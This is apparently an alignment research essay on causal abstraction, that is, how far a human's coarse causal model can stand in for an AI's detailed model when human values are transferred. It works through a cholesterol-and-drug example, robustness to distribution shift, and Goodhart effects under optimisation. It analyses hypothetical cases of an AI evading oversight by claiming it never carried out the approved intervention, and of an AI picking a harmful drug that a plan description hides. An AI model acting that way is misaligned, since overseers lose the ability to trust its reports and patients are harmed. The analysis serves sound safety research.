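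Reinterpretation keeps more of her values, but each reinterpretation in the table duplicates a variable that her model already has. Unless she merges the two, combinations such as "rites kept, ancestors unhappy" will again have no counterpart. Reinterpreting a variable may also make her beliefs about it false. If she thinks contented ancestors bring good harvests, that belief will be false in the AI's model once "content" just means that the family keeps the rites.

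The definitions of abstraction imply that something has to change, but they give no reason to prefer any of these options. Some people who lose a belief like this give up whatever rested on it, while others go on valuing the rites for the sake of the family or its history. If the AI chose for her, it would be deciding what she values, so it makes sense for it to explain the options and ask her.

### Changing a rule instead of fixing a value

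Nearly all the interventions so far fix a variable at some value, but people often want to change a rule, such as a hospital's prescribing policy. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* calls the first kind *hard* and the second *soft*. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another function, which may depend only on variables that the old equation could use. This restriction excludes many real policies, such as testing patients' blood before prescribing, which makes the prescription depend on a new variable.

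*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* also defines *parametric* interventions, in which a variable's new rule depends on its old one, as in "Raise every pension by a tenth." Many ordinary requests have this form, so a list of only hard interventions will miss much of what people ask for.

Some interventions on the fine model match a soft intervention on the coarse model but no hard one. In an example from the soft interventions paper, the fine model adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and stores the sum in binary as a "twos" digit and a "ones" digit. The coarse model stores the sum as one number. Fixing the ones digit at 1 leaves the sum at either 1 or 3, so no hard intervention on the sum matches it. The matching soft intervention sets the sum to 3 if both inputs are 1, and to 1 otherwise.

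Conversely, a soft intervention in the fine model can be a hard one in the coarse model. For example, the fine model might multiply two whole numbers while the coarse model records only whether each number is even. Doubling the second number is a soft intervention in the fine model, since the new value still depends on the old one. In the coarse model it is a hard intervention that sets "the second number is even" to true.

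One fine intervention can have two soft counterparts that differ only in states that never occur. The paper restores a unique counterpart by adding a requirement that must hold for every fine state, including those that no context produces. Applying the fine equations once to all the variables and then mapping the result to the coarse model must give the same state as mapping first and then applying the coarse equations once.

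This stricter condition has a benefit and a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. It rules out the earlier match between diets and a thermostat, even if the list contains only the diets. But it also rules out a sensible model that drops cholesterol and links diet directly to disease. In some states, someone on diet 0 has high LDL, although her constitution would give her neither kind of cholesterol on that diet. The fine equations then give her the disease at the next step, while the model without cholesterol predicts that she stays well. The paper states that its definition is equivalent to tau-abstraction when all the interventions are hard. These two cases suggest that this isn't true for short lists, since both are tau-abstractions when the list contains only the diets.

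### When an action counts as an intervention

A list of coarse interventions helps little if people can't agree which actions carry them out. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* begins with a dialogue on this problem. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will be unaffected. He does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. He tries something else, A keeps its usual distribution, and she takes this as proof. But she would have rejected any result that didn't fit her prediction, so the same exchange could have happened even if B caused A.

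The paper proves that if people interpret actions in Sofia's way, every causal model that fits the passive observations is valid, and no experiment can refute it. It also proves that anyone who accepts the following four requirements must interpret actions in this way, at least for actions that make some difference:

- If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
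- An action can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on what else is on the list.
- An action that creates dependencies which the causal graph excludes doesn't count as any intervention.

Each requirement looks reasonable, but we can't test a model without giving up at least one. One option, roughly, is to count any action that makes B equal to 5 as setting B to 5. This makes models testable, but it can rule out sensible ones when many actions are available. Another option is to count only the simplest way of making B equal to 5, which requires a measure of simplicity.

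The paper gives an example in which a coarse model's accuracy depends on that measure. A person can go to any of six positions, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and positions 2, 4 and 6 give −1. The coarse model distinguishes only left from right, and it predicts that going left gives +1 with probability 2/3. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random. If the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2 and gets −1.

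An AI told to "go left" could follow either interpretation in good faith. The paper predicts that such misunderstandings will become more likely when a language model proposes experiments and a human carries them out, since the two may not agree on what "intervene on B only" means. The dialogue also implies a risk for oversight. An AI that could interpret actions in Sofia's way could respond to every bad outcome by saying that it hadn't carried out the intervention people approved. So the list has to state in advance which actions count as which coarse interventions.

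### Letting the use of the values fix the list

Lorenz and Tull define abstraction relative to a set of *queries*, the questions that people use a model to answer. This suggests choosing among the four lists by writing down how the AI will use the person's values, finding every point where that procedure relies on her coarse model to predict the effect of an intervention, and requiring agreement on those interventions.

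| How the AI uses her values | Coarse interventions to include |
|---|---|
| It predicts outcomes in its own model and scores them with U(τ(v)) | None |
| She approves or rejects plans that it describes in her terms | Every description that a plan may use, with every method the AI may choose for it |
| It learns her values from her answers to questions | Those whose effects she considers when she answers |
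| Her utility depends on what would have happened otherwise | Those that her judgments mention, as well as any from the rows above |

The first row is plain value transfer, which doesn't use her causal beliefs. The last row may require agreement about individual cases as well as probabilities.

The queries also determine which outcomes matter. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) defines consistency relative to a chosen set of hard interventions on coarse variables, but for each intervention it requires agreement about every set of the remaining coarse variables. A person whose utility depends only on cholesterol and disease doesn't need that much agreement, because her model can be wrong about other variables, such as hospital costs.

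Suppose she reviews plans for the cholesterol clinic, and the AI may propose diets or "set T to 1". The list then contains diets and T←1, and her model fails because T←1 covers both drugs. She could learn a better model that uses K instead of T. Or she could forbid the AI to propose anything described as "set T to 1". That leaves only diets on the list, and her present model is good enough for those.

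This method works only if someone can write down how the AI evaluates plans. If the planner is a trained neural network, people may not know which questions it relies on, and their own judgments will raise questions they didn't foresee. There is then good reason to err toward a longer list of questions, because people will notice if a list that is too long makes sensible models fail the test, but nothing in the test will reveal the mistake if a list that is too short lets a wrong model pass.

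## AI actions that the human model cannot describe

The AI picks its actions from the fine model, and many of those actions have no proper equivalent in the human's coarse model, however carefully people choose the list of coarse interventions. Under the induced intervention map ω_τ, an action may have no counterpart, may correspond to doing nothing even though it has effects, or may share its counterpart with another action that has different effects.

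In the cholesterol example, a single action can fall into any of these cases, depending on the human's model. Setting L to 1 gives a person LDL and leaves her HDL unchanged. On diet 0, 82 per cent of people have no HDL, so this action would make them ill. The table gives the counterparts of this action and three others in three coarse models, all of which include diet and disease. One also includes total cholesterol, T, another records only whether the person has any cholesterol, and the last has no cholesterol variable.

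| Fine action | Chance of disease on diet 0 | Model with T | Model with "some" or "none" | Model with diet and disease only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L←1 | 0.82 | no counterpart | set to "some" | do nothing |
| H←1 | 0 | no counterpart | set to "some" | do nothing |
| (L,H)←(1,0) | 1 | T←1 | set to "some" | do nothing |
| (L,H)←(0,1) | 0 | T←1 | set to "some" | do nothing |

Raising LDL (L←1) has no counterpart in the model with T because T could then be either 1 or 2. Adding such an action to a plan also removes the plan's counterpart, so "assign diet 1" has a counterpart but "assign diet 1 and raise LDL" does not.

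In the model with only diet and disease, all eight ways of setting L, H or both correspond to doing nothing. If the AI assigns diet 1 and also gives the harmful drug, ω_τ maps the whole plan to "assign diet 1". The human then expects 5 per cent of people to fall ill, but everyone does. This is worse than if the plan had no counterpart in her model, because the description she receives looks complete.

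When two actions share a counterpart in the human model, the description is true but too vague. Both drugs set T to 1, and all four actions in the table give the person some cholesterol. The model with only the values "some" and "none" even contains everything the human's utility function needs, since she cares only whether T is at least 1 and whether the person is ill.

Leaving a variable out of a model is closely related to merging its values. Xia and Bareinboim treat leaving it out as removing the whole variable and merging its values as removing part of it. One can also think of an omitted variable as a coarse variable with a single possible value. Setting the coarse variable to that value is the same as doing nothing, so every action on the omitted variable has the same counterpart in the human model as inaction.

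### Changing the mass of a moving object

The problem also arises outside medicine and without probabilities, as an example from Beckers and Halpern shows. The fine model has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, each with its own outside cause. The coarse model has the object's kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass to any positive number leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height are still free, so it corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model.

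Changing the mass changes both the kinetic and the potential energy. If velocity, height and mass are all 1 in SI units, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81 joules. Setting the mass to 2 doubles both, so the coarse model fails in the same way as it did when someone cancelled the bus.

The other two problems also occur in this example, although the paper doesn't mention them. Setting only the velocity, to a nonzero value, has no counterpart because it ties the kinetic energy to the mass without fixing either energy, and it rules out some combinations, such as zero kinetic energy with positive potential energy. Setting velocity and mass together fixes the kinetic energy and leaves the potential energy open, but two settings with the same kinetic energy can give different potential energies at the same height. For example, a velocity of 1 with a mass of 2 and a velocity of √2 with a mass of 1 both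 give a kinetic energy of 1, but at a height of 1 the potential energy is 19.62 in the first case and 9.81 in the second.

(This also means that the example fails only one of the two requirements for strong abstraction, not both as the paper states. Every intervention on the energies has a fine counterpart, but the models don't always agree.)

Beckers and Halpern get a usable tau-abstraction by allowing only two kinds of action: doing nothing, and setting all three fine-grained variables at once. This restriction is reasonable for studying the energy of a falling stone, but less so if an AI can load a moving lorry, because a person who worries about crashes and thinks in terms of energy would be told that nothing had happened.

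### How the definitions treat these actions

Under an exact transformation, the modeller can leave any of these actions off the list or, as with the two drugs earlier, include them under a translation she chooses. But no translation works for L←1 in the model with T. This action leads to disease with a total of 1 for 82 per cent of people on diet 0 and to health with a total of 2 for the rest, and no setting of the coarse variables produces that mixture.

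Under tau-abstraction she can't choose the translation, so if the human's model omits cholesterol, she can only leave the harmful drug off the list.

Strong abstraction covers every action that has a counterpart in the human model, so it fails if an action with effects corresponds to doing nothing, or if two actions with different effects share a counterpart. But it ignores actions without a counterpart, however harmful. The model with K (none, harmful or protected) therefore passes, although it gives the human no prediction about L←1, which would make most people on diet 0 ill.

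Each of the four fine variables can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, which gives 81 possible interventions, including doing nothing. Of these, 27 have no counterpart in the human's model when it contains K, and 36 have none when it contains T. In the example with 99 voters, each group has 33 votes, and only about one in 650,000 of the ways to fix some, all or none of them sets the group's total.

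Averaging in approximate abstraction can hide the error from an action that the human model cannot describe. Beckers and colleagues average the error over the methods of carrying out a coarse intervention, and doing nothing counts as a coarse intervention. Suppose everyone is on diet 0, the human's model omits cholesterol, and "do nothing" means giving the harmful drug 1 per cent of the time. The drug changes the outcome for 98 per cent of people, each by 5 units of utility, so the average error is 0.01 × 0.98 × 5 = 0.049. An AI that chose to give the drug would cause an error of 4.9, which is 100 times larger.

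### Leaving out a variable that has effects

Under a literal reading of strong abstraction, the human's model may leave out only variables that don't affect anything in it, such as a note in a patient's file, because setting an omitted variable counts as doing nothing in her model. A model that links diet directly to disease fails because it omits the steps between them, even if it correctly predicts how every diet affects every patient.

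*Causal Abstraction* uses the same matching rule for interventions and remarks that its way of omitting variables "essentially guarantees perfect insensitivity" to them. But one of its own examples breaks the rule. The fine model computes the larger of two positive numbers, X₁ and X₂, in these steps:

- Y₁ is X₁ − X₂, or 0 if that is negative.
- Y₂ is X₂ − X₁, or 0 if that is negative.
- Y₃ is X₁ + X₂.
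- The output is half the sum of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃.

The paper drops Y₃ and makes the output depend directly on X₁ and X₂. It calls the resulting model a constructive abstraction of the original.

For the numbers 3 and 1, both models give 3. If someone also sets Y₃ to 0, the fine model gives ½(2 + 0 + 0) = 1. The coarse model doesn't contain Y₃, so it still gives 3. Under the paper's definition, the coarse counterpart of this intervention is setting only the two numbers, so the models should agree. The definition presumably isn't meant to cover interventions on omitted variables, but it does.

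The later definitions that allow setting only whole clusters, such as Lorenz and Tull's, do exclude such interventions. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) uses a similar framework, which begins with a list of "relevant" fine variables. It also describes a way to simplify a model by moving some of its variables to the outside factors, for instance because nobody can observe them any longer.

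The model with only diet and disease passes such tests, including for people whose cholesterol switches from one kind to the other. But outside factors stand for influences that no one in the model sets, whereas the AI's drugs set L and H. The later definitions therefore show that the human's model is correct as long as no one sets the variables she omitted. A scientist who omits a variable usually has good reason to assume that no one will set it. If an AI can set the variable, someone has to prevent it from doing so for the assumption to hold.

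### Four responses

People could forbid actions that the human model cannot describe, leave them unscored, score them only by their outcomes, or extend the model to describe them. The papers on causal abstraction don't compare these responses.

One option is to let the AI take only actions on which the two models agree. The human's predictions about its plans are then always correct, and she can approve or reject the plans in her own terms. Forbidding only the actions that have no counterpart in the human's model would not be enough. It would block L←1 in the model with T, but it would allow both drugs, since ω_τ translates them as T←1. In the model without cholesterol, it would block nothing. The AI therefore has to run both models on each action and compare the results.

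The restriction also excludes good actions. In the model with T, the AI may only assign diets, the better of which is worth 0.25, although H←1 and the good drug are each worth 1. Outside the example, the restriction would exclude many more good actions, because nearly every physical action sets things that people have no words for. It suits an AI with a few well-understood actions.

One option is to leave actions that the human's model can't describe unscored. This accurately reflects her model, which implies nothing about L←1 when it contains T. But an AI that ranks plans by number has to either give an unscored plan some number or leave it out, which is the same as forbidding it. Suppose the number is 0, and consider a patient who has LDL but no HDL on either diet. Both diets are worth −4 to her, so the AI prefers any unscored action. H←1 would cure her and L←1 would change nothing, but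 both score 0, so the AI can't tell from the scores which is better. Leaving actions unscored works better as a reason for the AI to stop and ask someone, although it then has to explain an action that her model can't express.

Value transfer scores these actions only by the state that results, so it gives a value in all three cases. For people on diet 0, in the model with T, L←1 is worth 1 − 5 × 0.82 = −3.1 and H←1 is worth 1. These figures are correct even though neither action has a counterpart in the human model. This seems the best of the four responses for an AI that predicts outcomes well and doesn't need a person's approval for each plan.

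This score has two drawbacks. First, it omits anything that τ leaves out. If the good drug also damages the kidneys, and the human's model has no variable for kidneys, the drug still scores 1, although she would probably object if she knew. Second, she may care about the action itself as well as its result. For example, she may think it wrong to give people drugs without their consent, but the score can't reflect that if her model has no variable for drugs or for consent.

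**One option is to extend the human's model.** Replacing T with K separates the drugs, as before, and also gives H←1 a counterpart. Replacing T with L and H gives every action in the table a counterpart. For the moving object, we can add mass as a third coarse variable that influences both energies, so that loading the object no longer counts as doing nothing. Setting its speed to a number other than 0 still has no counterpart unless we replace the energies with speed, height and mass. The result is nearly the fine model, so the human gains little from a separate coarse one.

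An extension doesn't have to cover a person's whole model. Schooltink and Zennaro study *embeddings*, in which several detailed models each describe only part of a coarser one. In their example, one model covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, another covers wolves, eagles, two kinds of deer and squirrels, and together they fill in a coarse model of the ecosystem. Schooltink and Zennaro use embeddings to combine datasets, but a clinic's model could similarly fill in the part of a person's model that links diet to disease without changing her beliefs about work and family.

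Extending the model takes her time and attention, and it also requires new value judgments. Her utility function doesn't mention kidneys, and the easiest way to extend it is to keep the old scores, which assumes that she doesn't care about kidneys. Only she can say whether that is true. This problem matters most for omitted variables, because she may care about them in their own right. It is smaller for L←1 and the two drugs, because their effects on everything she values already show up in T and disease. She needs a finer model of them only if she has to predict or approve what the AI does.

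## Whether the correspondence must hold for every distribution when an AI creates new situations

A list of interventions specifies which actions the human's model and the AI's must agree about, but not the circumstances in which they must agree. An exact transformation has to match under one distribution over the outside factors, usually the one people have observed so far, while a uniform transformation has to match under every distribution. The choice affects value transfer because an AI acting on a large scale is likely to change the distribution.

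### States that have never occurred

In the cholesterol example, nobody on either diet has both LDL and HDL, so the total T is never 2. The human's model predicts that a person with T=2 would be well. Suppose a friend shares her values and all her other beliefs but thinks T=2 always causes disease. For each diet, the two models predict the same probabilities. If the list contains only the diets, both models are exact transformations of the AI's model, but T=2 is worth 1 in her model and −4 in her friend's.

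In the AI's model, HDL prevents the disease, so the friend is wrong, but no trial of the diets would reveal the error. This is an example of Beckers and Halpern's objection that an exact transformation can be arbitrary on states of probability zero.

If the AI's plans bring a share q of people to T=2, the two models' expected values differ by 5q. This difference is small if T=2 is merely rare. When none of 1,000 patients has T=2, the usual statistical bound puts its probability below about 0.3 per cent, so a wrong belief about T=2 changes the expected value by at most 0.015 per person. But that bound assumes that future patients come from the same population, and a plan that gave everyone both kinds of cholesterol would raise the difference to 5.

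Uniformity exposes the friend's mistake if the AI's model contains a constitution that produces both kinds of cholesterol on some diet, even if nobody has that constitution. Adding the intervention (L,H)←(1,1) to the list would also expose the mistake, without any requirement about distributions.

### The case for every distribution

Interventions in the model don't set the outside factors, but an AI can still change their distribution by choosing whom it treats, or through side effects that the model of the clinic leaves out.

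Suppose the AI opens a branch in a region where people with T=1 have LDL as often as HDL, although the totals on each diet are the same as before. Diet 0 is now worth 0.2 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.3, and diet 1 is worth 0.5 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.75. The human's model still gives 0.1 and 0.25, so she approves the worse diet, even though her model was exact for the first region and was checked correctly there.

If nobody's cholesterol switches from one kind to the other, her model is also a uniform transformation, so it can be repaired by raising the chance of disease at T=1 from 0.1 to 0.5. Someone still has to tell her the new figure, so an AI that asks for her approval in a new region should include it with the plan.

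### A gas that gathers in one half of its box

The case against requiring the correspondence to hold for every distribution is that many good concepts hold only statistically. Rubenstein and colleagues describe temperature and pressure as statistical properties of a large number of particles. A simpler macroscopic law is that a gas spread evenly through a box stays evenly spread. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the usual picture behind such laws, in which a complete state of the gas lists every particle's position and momentum, a fixed rule takes each state to the next, and people observe the result with limited precision.

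Some complete states break the law. If a gas expanded from the left half of the box to fill the whole, and the velocity of every particle were then reversed, the particles would retrace their paths and the gas would gather in the left half again. Before gathering, it would look like any other evenly spread gas. A human model that contains the law therefore isn't a uniform transformation of a model of the particles.

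If each particle is equally likely to be in either half, the chance that 100 particles are all on the left is about 1 in 10³⁰. For the 10²² particles in a litre of gas, the share on the left typically differs from one half by about five parts in a trillion. Strictly, even an exact transformation fails here, because the law gives probability 0 to something that could happen. The error is negligible on average but as large as it can be in the worst context.

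A defender of uniformity can add a chance factor to the human's law, so that the gas stays evenly spread except in freak cases, and have the context map send the freak states to those cases. *What Is a Macrostate?* makes a related concession in a footnote, which says that probability distributions over macroscopic variables should strictly define macroscopic states. The repair works unless the allowed interventions include setting the particles. In that case, an ordinary arrangement and a reversed one both correspond to "spread the gas evenly" but lead to different results in the same context.

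*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) avoids the difficulty by defining a coarse intervention as an average over the fine interventions it groups together, so the grouped states don't have to be equivalent. This works very well for the gas, because the freak arrangements have almost no weight in the average, but it works badly for cholesterol. Under a plain average over the two drugs, T←1 causes disease half the time and has a value of −1.5, which is right for neither drug.

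*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) still requires the two models to match for every setting of the outside factors, and derives its measure of error from that requirement.

The gas law would still hold after almost any change an AI could make, because nobody can arrange the velocities of 10²² particles. Other statistical laws are easier to break. Suppose an insurance fund covers 10,000 people, each with a 1 in 100 chance of making a claim each year, and it can pay 150 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the fund expects 100 a year and runs out of money about once in a million years. Now suppose everyone takes the same AI's advice, and each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that the advice is bad and everyone has to claim. Each person's risk is unchanged, but the fund runs out of money about once a century. Both laws fail in some contexts, so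 both would fail a test that covers every context. A more useful test would check whether anything the AI might do makes those contexts likely.

### Agreement over a set of distributions

In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) propose a middle position in which the two models have to agree for every distribution in a chosen set around the observed one. They compare choosing this set to choosing a list of relevant interventions, since in both cases the modeller keeps only what is plausible or meaningful.

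The distance between distributions is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each way of moving the probability has a total, which is the sum of each amount moved times the square of the distance it moves. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest total. The set contains every fine distribution within one radius of the observed fine distribution, paired with every coarse distribution within another radius of the observed coarse one.

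The method learns a state map from data. It recovers the outside factors by subtracting what the equations predict from what people observed, and then looks for the linear map τ that achieves

minimum over τ of the maximum over distributions in the set of the average over interventions of the gap between τ(Fine(i)) and Coarse(ω(i)).

In practice, the algorithm alternates between disturbing the outside factors to widen the gap and adjusting τ to narrow it. When both radii are 0, it learns an approximate version of an exact transformation.

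Felekis and colleagues appear to be wrong that a very large radius approximates a uniform transformation. A uniform transformation lets the coarse distribution depend on the fine one, but in their setup the two vary independently, so even a perfect state map has a worst-case gap above zero once the coarse distribution can vary at all. As the radii grow, the best linear map shrinks toward one that sends every fine state to the same coarse state, because such a map can't amplify a disturbance. Transferring values through that map would give every outcome the same score.

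They also argue that nobody can learn a uniform transformation from data, since this would take data from infinitely many distributions. This is less of an obstacle when people can run the AI's model, because they can check contexts one at a time, although there may be far too many to check them all.

### What the experiments found

The experiments train a map on clean data and test it on data with added noise. In one example, the detailed model has variables for smoking, tar and lung cancer, and the coarse model drops tar. In another, the coarse model reduces six variables about lung cancer to three. The table gives the average gap between the models when the outside factors have a bell-shaped distribution, with the same radius for both levels.

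| Radius | Three variables, clean | Three variables, noisy | Six variables, clean | Six variables, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no robustness) | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
| 0.11 (from the theorem below) | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 22.99 |

With a well-chosen radius, the method loses a little accuracy on clean data but is much more accurate on noisy data. Doubling the radius from 4 to 8 barely changes the figures, perhaps because the search for the worst case stopped before it reached the edge of the larger set.

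The advantage was less clear on real measurements from battery manufacturing. With heavy noise, the average error fell from 320 to 268, but the standard deviations were about 150. On coloured images of handwritten digits rotated by 30 degrees, the relative error fell from 1,781 per cent to 28 per cent at a radius of 20.

The radius of 0.11 comes from a theorem. Given enough samples, the true distribution lies within a certain radius of the observed one with high probability, and this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N samples and d variables, when d is more than 2. With six variables, halving the radius takes 64 times as much data. The formula also contains constants that Felekis and colleagues had to set by hand. In the table the theorem's radius is too small, and with three variables it does worse than no robustness. For the images it is 61.69, about three times the best radius.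 Felekis and colleagues found the best radius in each setting from the results, which people wouldn't have before deploying an AI.

For value transfer, the theorem has a more basic limitation. It accounts for having seen too few samples of the present world, but not for the ways an AI's plans may change that world. Random noise is also a crude approximation of such changes. Felekis and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles only linear state maps and needs the intervention map and both causal graphs in advance. A linear map can compute total cholesterol but not the three-valued variable K (none, harmful or protected).

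### Situations the AI has not modelled

Uniformity covers every distribution over the fine model's contexts, but no situation outside those contexts. Suppose the clinic puts so many people on diet 1 that food producers start to use a cheaper fat. If the new fat only raises LDL, the population behaves like one with a different mix of constitutions, and uniformity covers it. But if the fat produces a third kind of cholesterol that stops HDL from protecting people, someone with H=1 can now fall ill. This happens in no context of the AI's model, because its equation for disease has no outside factor. The human's model could be a perfect uniform transformation of the AI's, and both would still be wrong. Value transfer doesn't help either, because it scores the outcomes that the AI predicts.

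A fine model's contexts cover more surprises if every equation has its own outside factor. Felekis and colleagues assume such models and argue that an error in an equation then looks like a disturbance of its outside factor. They tested this by training on linear equations and then replacing them with wavy ones. With three variables, the theorem's radius cut the error from 2.96 to 0.40. With six variables, it gave an error of 6.01, slightly worse than the 5.86 without robustness, although a radius of 2 gave 3.99. However, an error in an equation depends on that equation's causes, so it changes when someone intervenes on them. The paper also assumes that outside factors are independent of one another.

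More outside factors also make uniformity harder to satisfy. If the AI's model allows that anyone might fall ill whatever their cholesterol, the human's model has to allow it too. Fewer human concepts will therefore satisfy uniformity when the AI allows for more ways of being wrong, which is another reason to prefer requiring the correspondence only for a limited set of distributions.

### How wide the set has to be

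For value transfer, people can keep τ fixed and ask how far the distribution could move before the human's model recommends the wrong option. In the cholesterol population without switchers, diet 1 beats diet 0 by 0.15. The most damaging change to one person moves that person's comparison by 6. It happens when someone who would have HDL on diet 1 and neither kind on diet 0 would instead have LDL on diet 1 and HDL on diet 0. The human's choice of diet therefore stays correct under any change that affects fewer than 2.5 per cent of people. For some other populations that fit the same trial results, the limit is 1.5 per cent.

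The set of distributions has to be at least as wide as the change that the AI will cause. People can gather evidence about the size of that change by comparing populations before and after earlier plans of similar size. They can also introduce a plan in stages and measure the outside factors, or something that depends on them, at each stage. About 200 blood tests on people with T=1 would be enough to tell whether the share with LDL is still a tenth or has risen to a fifth, the point at which T=1 is worth nothing to the human. If the share changes as the plan grows, the old figures are not a safe basis for approving the next stage.

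The AI can also simulate the population that its plan would produce and report how much it differs from the observed one, but this covers only changes that the AI has modelled. For other changes, the best evidence is probably whether its predictions fail more often in situations that its earlier plans created than in familiar ones. If they do, no set of distributions over its present contexts is wide enough, and the AI needs a better model before anyone relies on the agreement between its model and the human's.

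## What optimisation does to a correspondence that fails in places

A coarse model can be right about nearly every case and wrong about a few. Beckers and colleagues defend tolerating these errors, arguing that the whole point of an abstraction is often to exclude rare boundary cases, such as a gas that is out of equilibrium when someone applies the ideal gas law. This is reasonable for a scientist, because nothing pushes her experiments toward the exceptions, but an AI's search for high-scoring plans can lead it to them.

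### A tie between two drugs

In the human's model, "set T to 1" has a value of 0.5, whichever drug the AI uses. Suppose the AI subtracts each plan's cost from its score, and the harmful drug costs 0.01 while the good drug costs 0.02. The harmful drug then scores 0.49 and the good one 0.48, so the AI gives everyone the harmful drug. After costs, that drug is actually worth −4.01 and the good one 0.98, so the AI's choice saves 0.01 in cost but leaves the outcome 4.99 worse overall. The AI would have made the same choice to save a millionth. If it had scored the drugs by value transfer, it would have chosen the harmful one only if that drug were cheaper by more than 5.

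Resource use, list order or a rounding error can each break a tie. Resource use is a particularly bad tie-breaker, because a method may use fewer resources precisely because it skips something that the human's concept doesn't track. An AI told to bring a room to a given average temperature on as little fuel as possible would overheat one corner if that saved fuel.

### What a worst-case bound guarantees

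The bound for approximate abstraction takes one line to derive. Write S(a) for the human model's score for option a, and V(a) for its true value, which here means its value in the AI's model. If the two differ by at most e for every option, c has the highest score and b is really best, then

V(c) ≥ S(c) − e ≥ S(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e.

In general, the 2e bound on the loss cannot be improved. If two options are worth 0 and 2e and both score e, each score is off by e, which is within the limit, but the AI may still pick the option worth 0.

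The same steps show that the loss is at most the amount by which the scores overrate c plus the amount by which they underrate b. For the drugs, this is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, which is exactly the difference between them. Errors on other options don't add to the loss. If a poison is worth −50 and scores −20, the error is 30, but the AI still won't choose it. A limit on every error is therefore stricter than necessary, but nobody knows in advance which two options will matter.

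### What an average error allows

People usually measure the average error over the cases they have. An option that made up a share p of those cases contributes p times its error to the average, so if the average is d, the option's error can be as large as d/p. At T=1, when people use the good drug nine times in ten, the average error is 0.9, so an option with a share of 0.1 could have an error of up to 9. The harmful drug's error is 4.5, half of that limit, because the good drug's smaller but more frequent error contributes the other half of the average.

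The next table shows what happens if past practice used the harmful drug less often and the human's model learned its probabilities from that practice.

| Past share of the harmful drug | Human's value for T←1 | Average error | Error on the harmful drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.099 | 4.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.00999 | 4.995 |

As practice improves, the average error falls toward zero, but the human's model becomes more wrong about the harmful drug and gives "set T to 1" a higher score. An AI that breaks the tie by cost would then be more likely to choose T←1, and would still carry it out with the harmful drug. For a method that the AI has just invented, p is 0, so the average error puts no limit on how wrong the model can be about that method.

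### Why more search makes rare errors common

Value transfer removes the tie between the drugs, but the state map τ can still be wrong in places. Suppose one plan in a thousand leads to a state that τ maps wrongly, and therefore scores higher than any sound plan. Someone who considers ten plans and takes the highest-scoring one picks such a plan about 1 per cent of the time. With the same state map, the figure is 63 per cent for an AI that considers 1,000 plans and over 99.99 per cent for one that considers 10,000.

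*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes failures of this kind as forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone selects for it. It distinguishes four forms and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power. The last is the adversarial form, in which something deliberately exploits the measure. If the adversary arises from the system's own optimisation, that optimisation must first be powerful enough to produce it. A state map that passes tests with a weak planner may therefore fail with a stronger one.

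In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth supposes an extreme case in which no faithful and robust translation exists between human concepts and those of a very capable AI. He argues that people would then die as soon as the AI applied enough optimisation pressure for the translation to fail. He gives a probability of roughly 10 to 20 per cent that the assumption is basically right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose view Wentworth was trying to explain, replied that he expects some agreement on purely predictive concepts such as electrons, less on concepts about actions, and least on concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, including human values. If Yudkowsky is right, the errors would be concentrated in the concepts that matter most to people, and an average over all concepts would hide them.

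### When the best coarse option stays best

Research on choosing actions through an abstraction gives conditions under which such errors don't change the decision. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) study bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among actions and has to learn their average rewards. They link a fine bandit problem to a coarse one and ask whether the best fine action corresponds to the best coarse action.

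Even an exact abstraction can change which action is best. Suppose fine rewards of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to coarse rewards of 0, 1 and 10. One action always gives 1 in the fine model, and another gives 2 a fifth of the time and otherwise 0. Their average rewards are 1 and 0.4 in the fine model but 1 and 2 in the coarse one, so the best action changes even though every distribution matches. In a simulation with an exact abstraction that failed to preserve the best action, an algorithm that carried the best fine action over to the coarse problem kept losing reward throughout.

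Value transfer avoids this problem because it uses the human's own utility numbers for fine states. The problem returns if people only rate outcomes as poor, acceptable or excellent and an engineer chooses the numbers.

Zennaro and colleagues also prove that the best action carries over if the largest error in the predicted rewards, plus the largest distortion that the state map causes in the rewards, is at most half the gap between the best action and the next best. Value transfer causes no distortion, so only the prediction error counts. Among the two diets and two drugs, the best option is worth 1 and the next best 0.25, so the condition allows an error of at most 0.375, but the error on the harmful drug is at least 4.5.

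The condition also rules out ties between the best method and a worse one. If two methods share a coarse counterpart, the true value of each is within the total error of the same coarse score, so their true values differ by at most twice the total error. If that is smaller than the gap, the two can't be the best method and a worse one. The human's concept of total cholesterol allows such a tie, so it fails the condition.

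Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, work in the other direction, from a coarse model that takes few resources to use to a fine one that takes many. They prove that the coarse counterpart of the best fine action scores below the best coarse action by at most twice the total error. Their algorithm discards the coarse actions outside that margin and tries all the fine actions that correspond to the rest.

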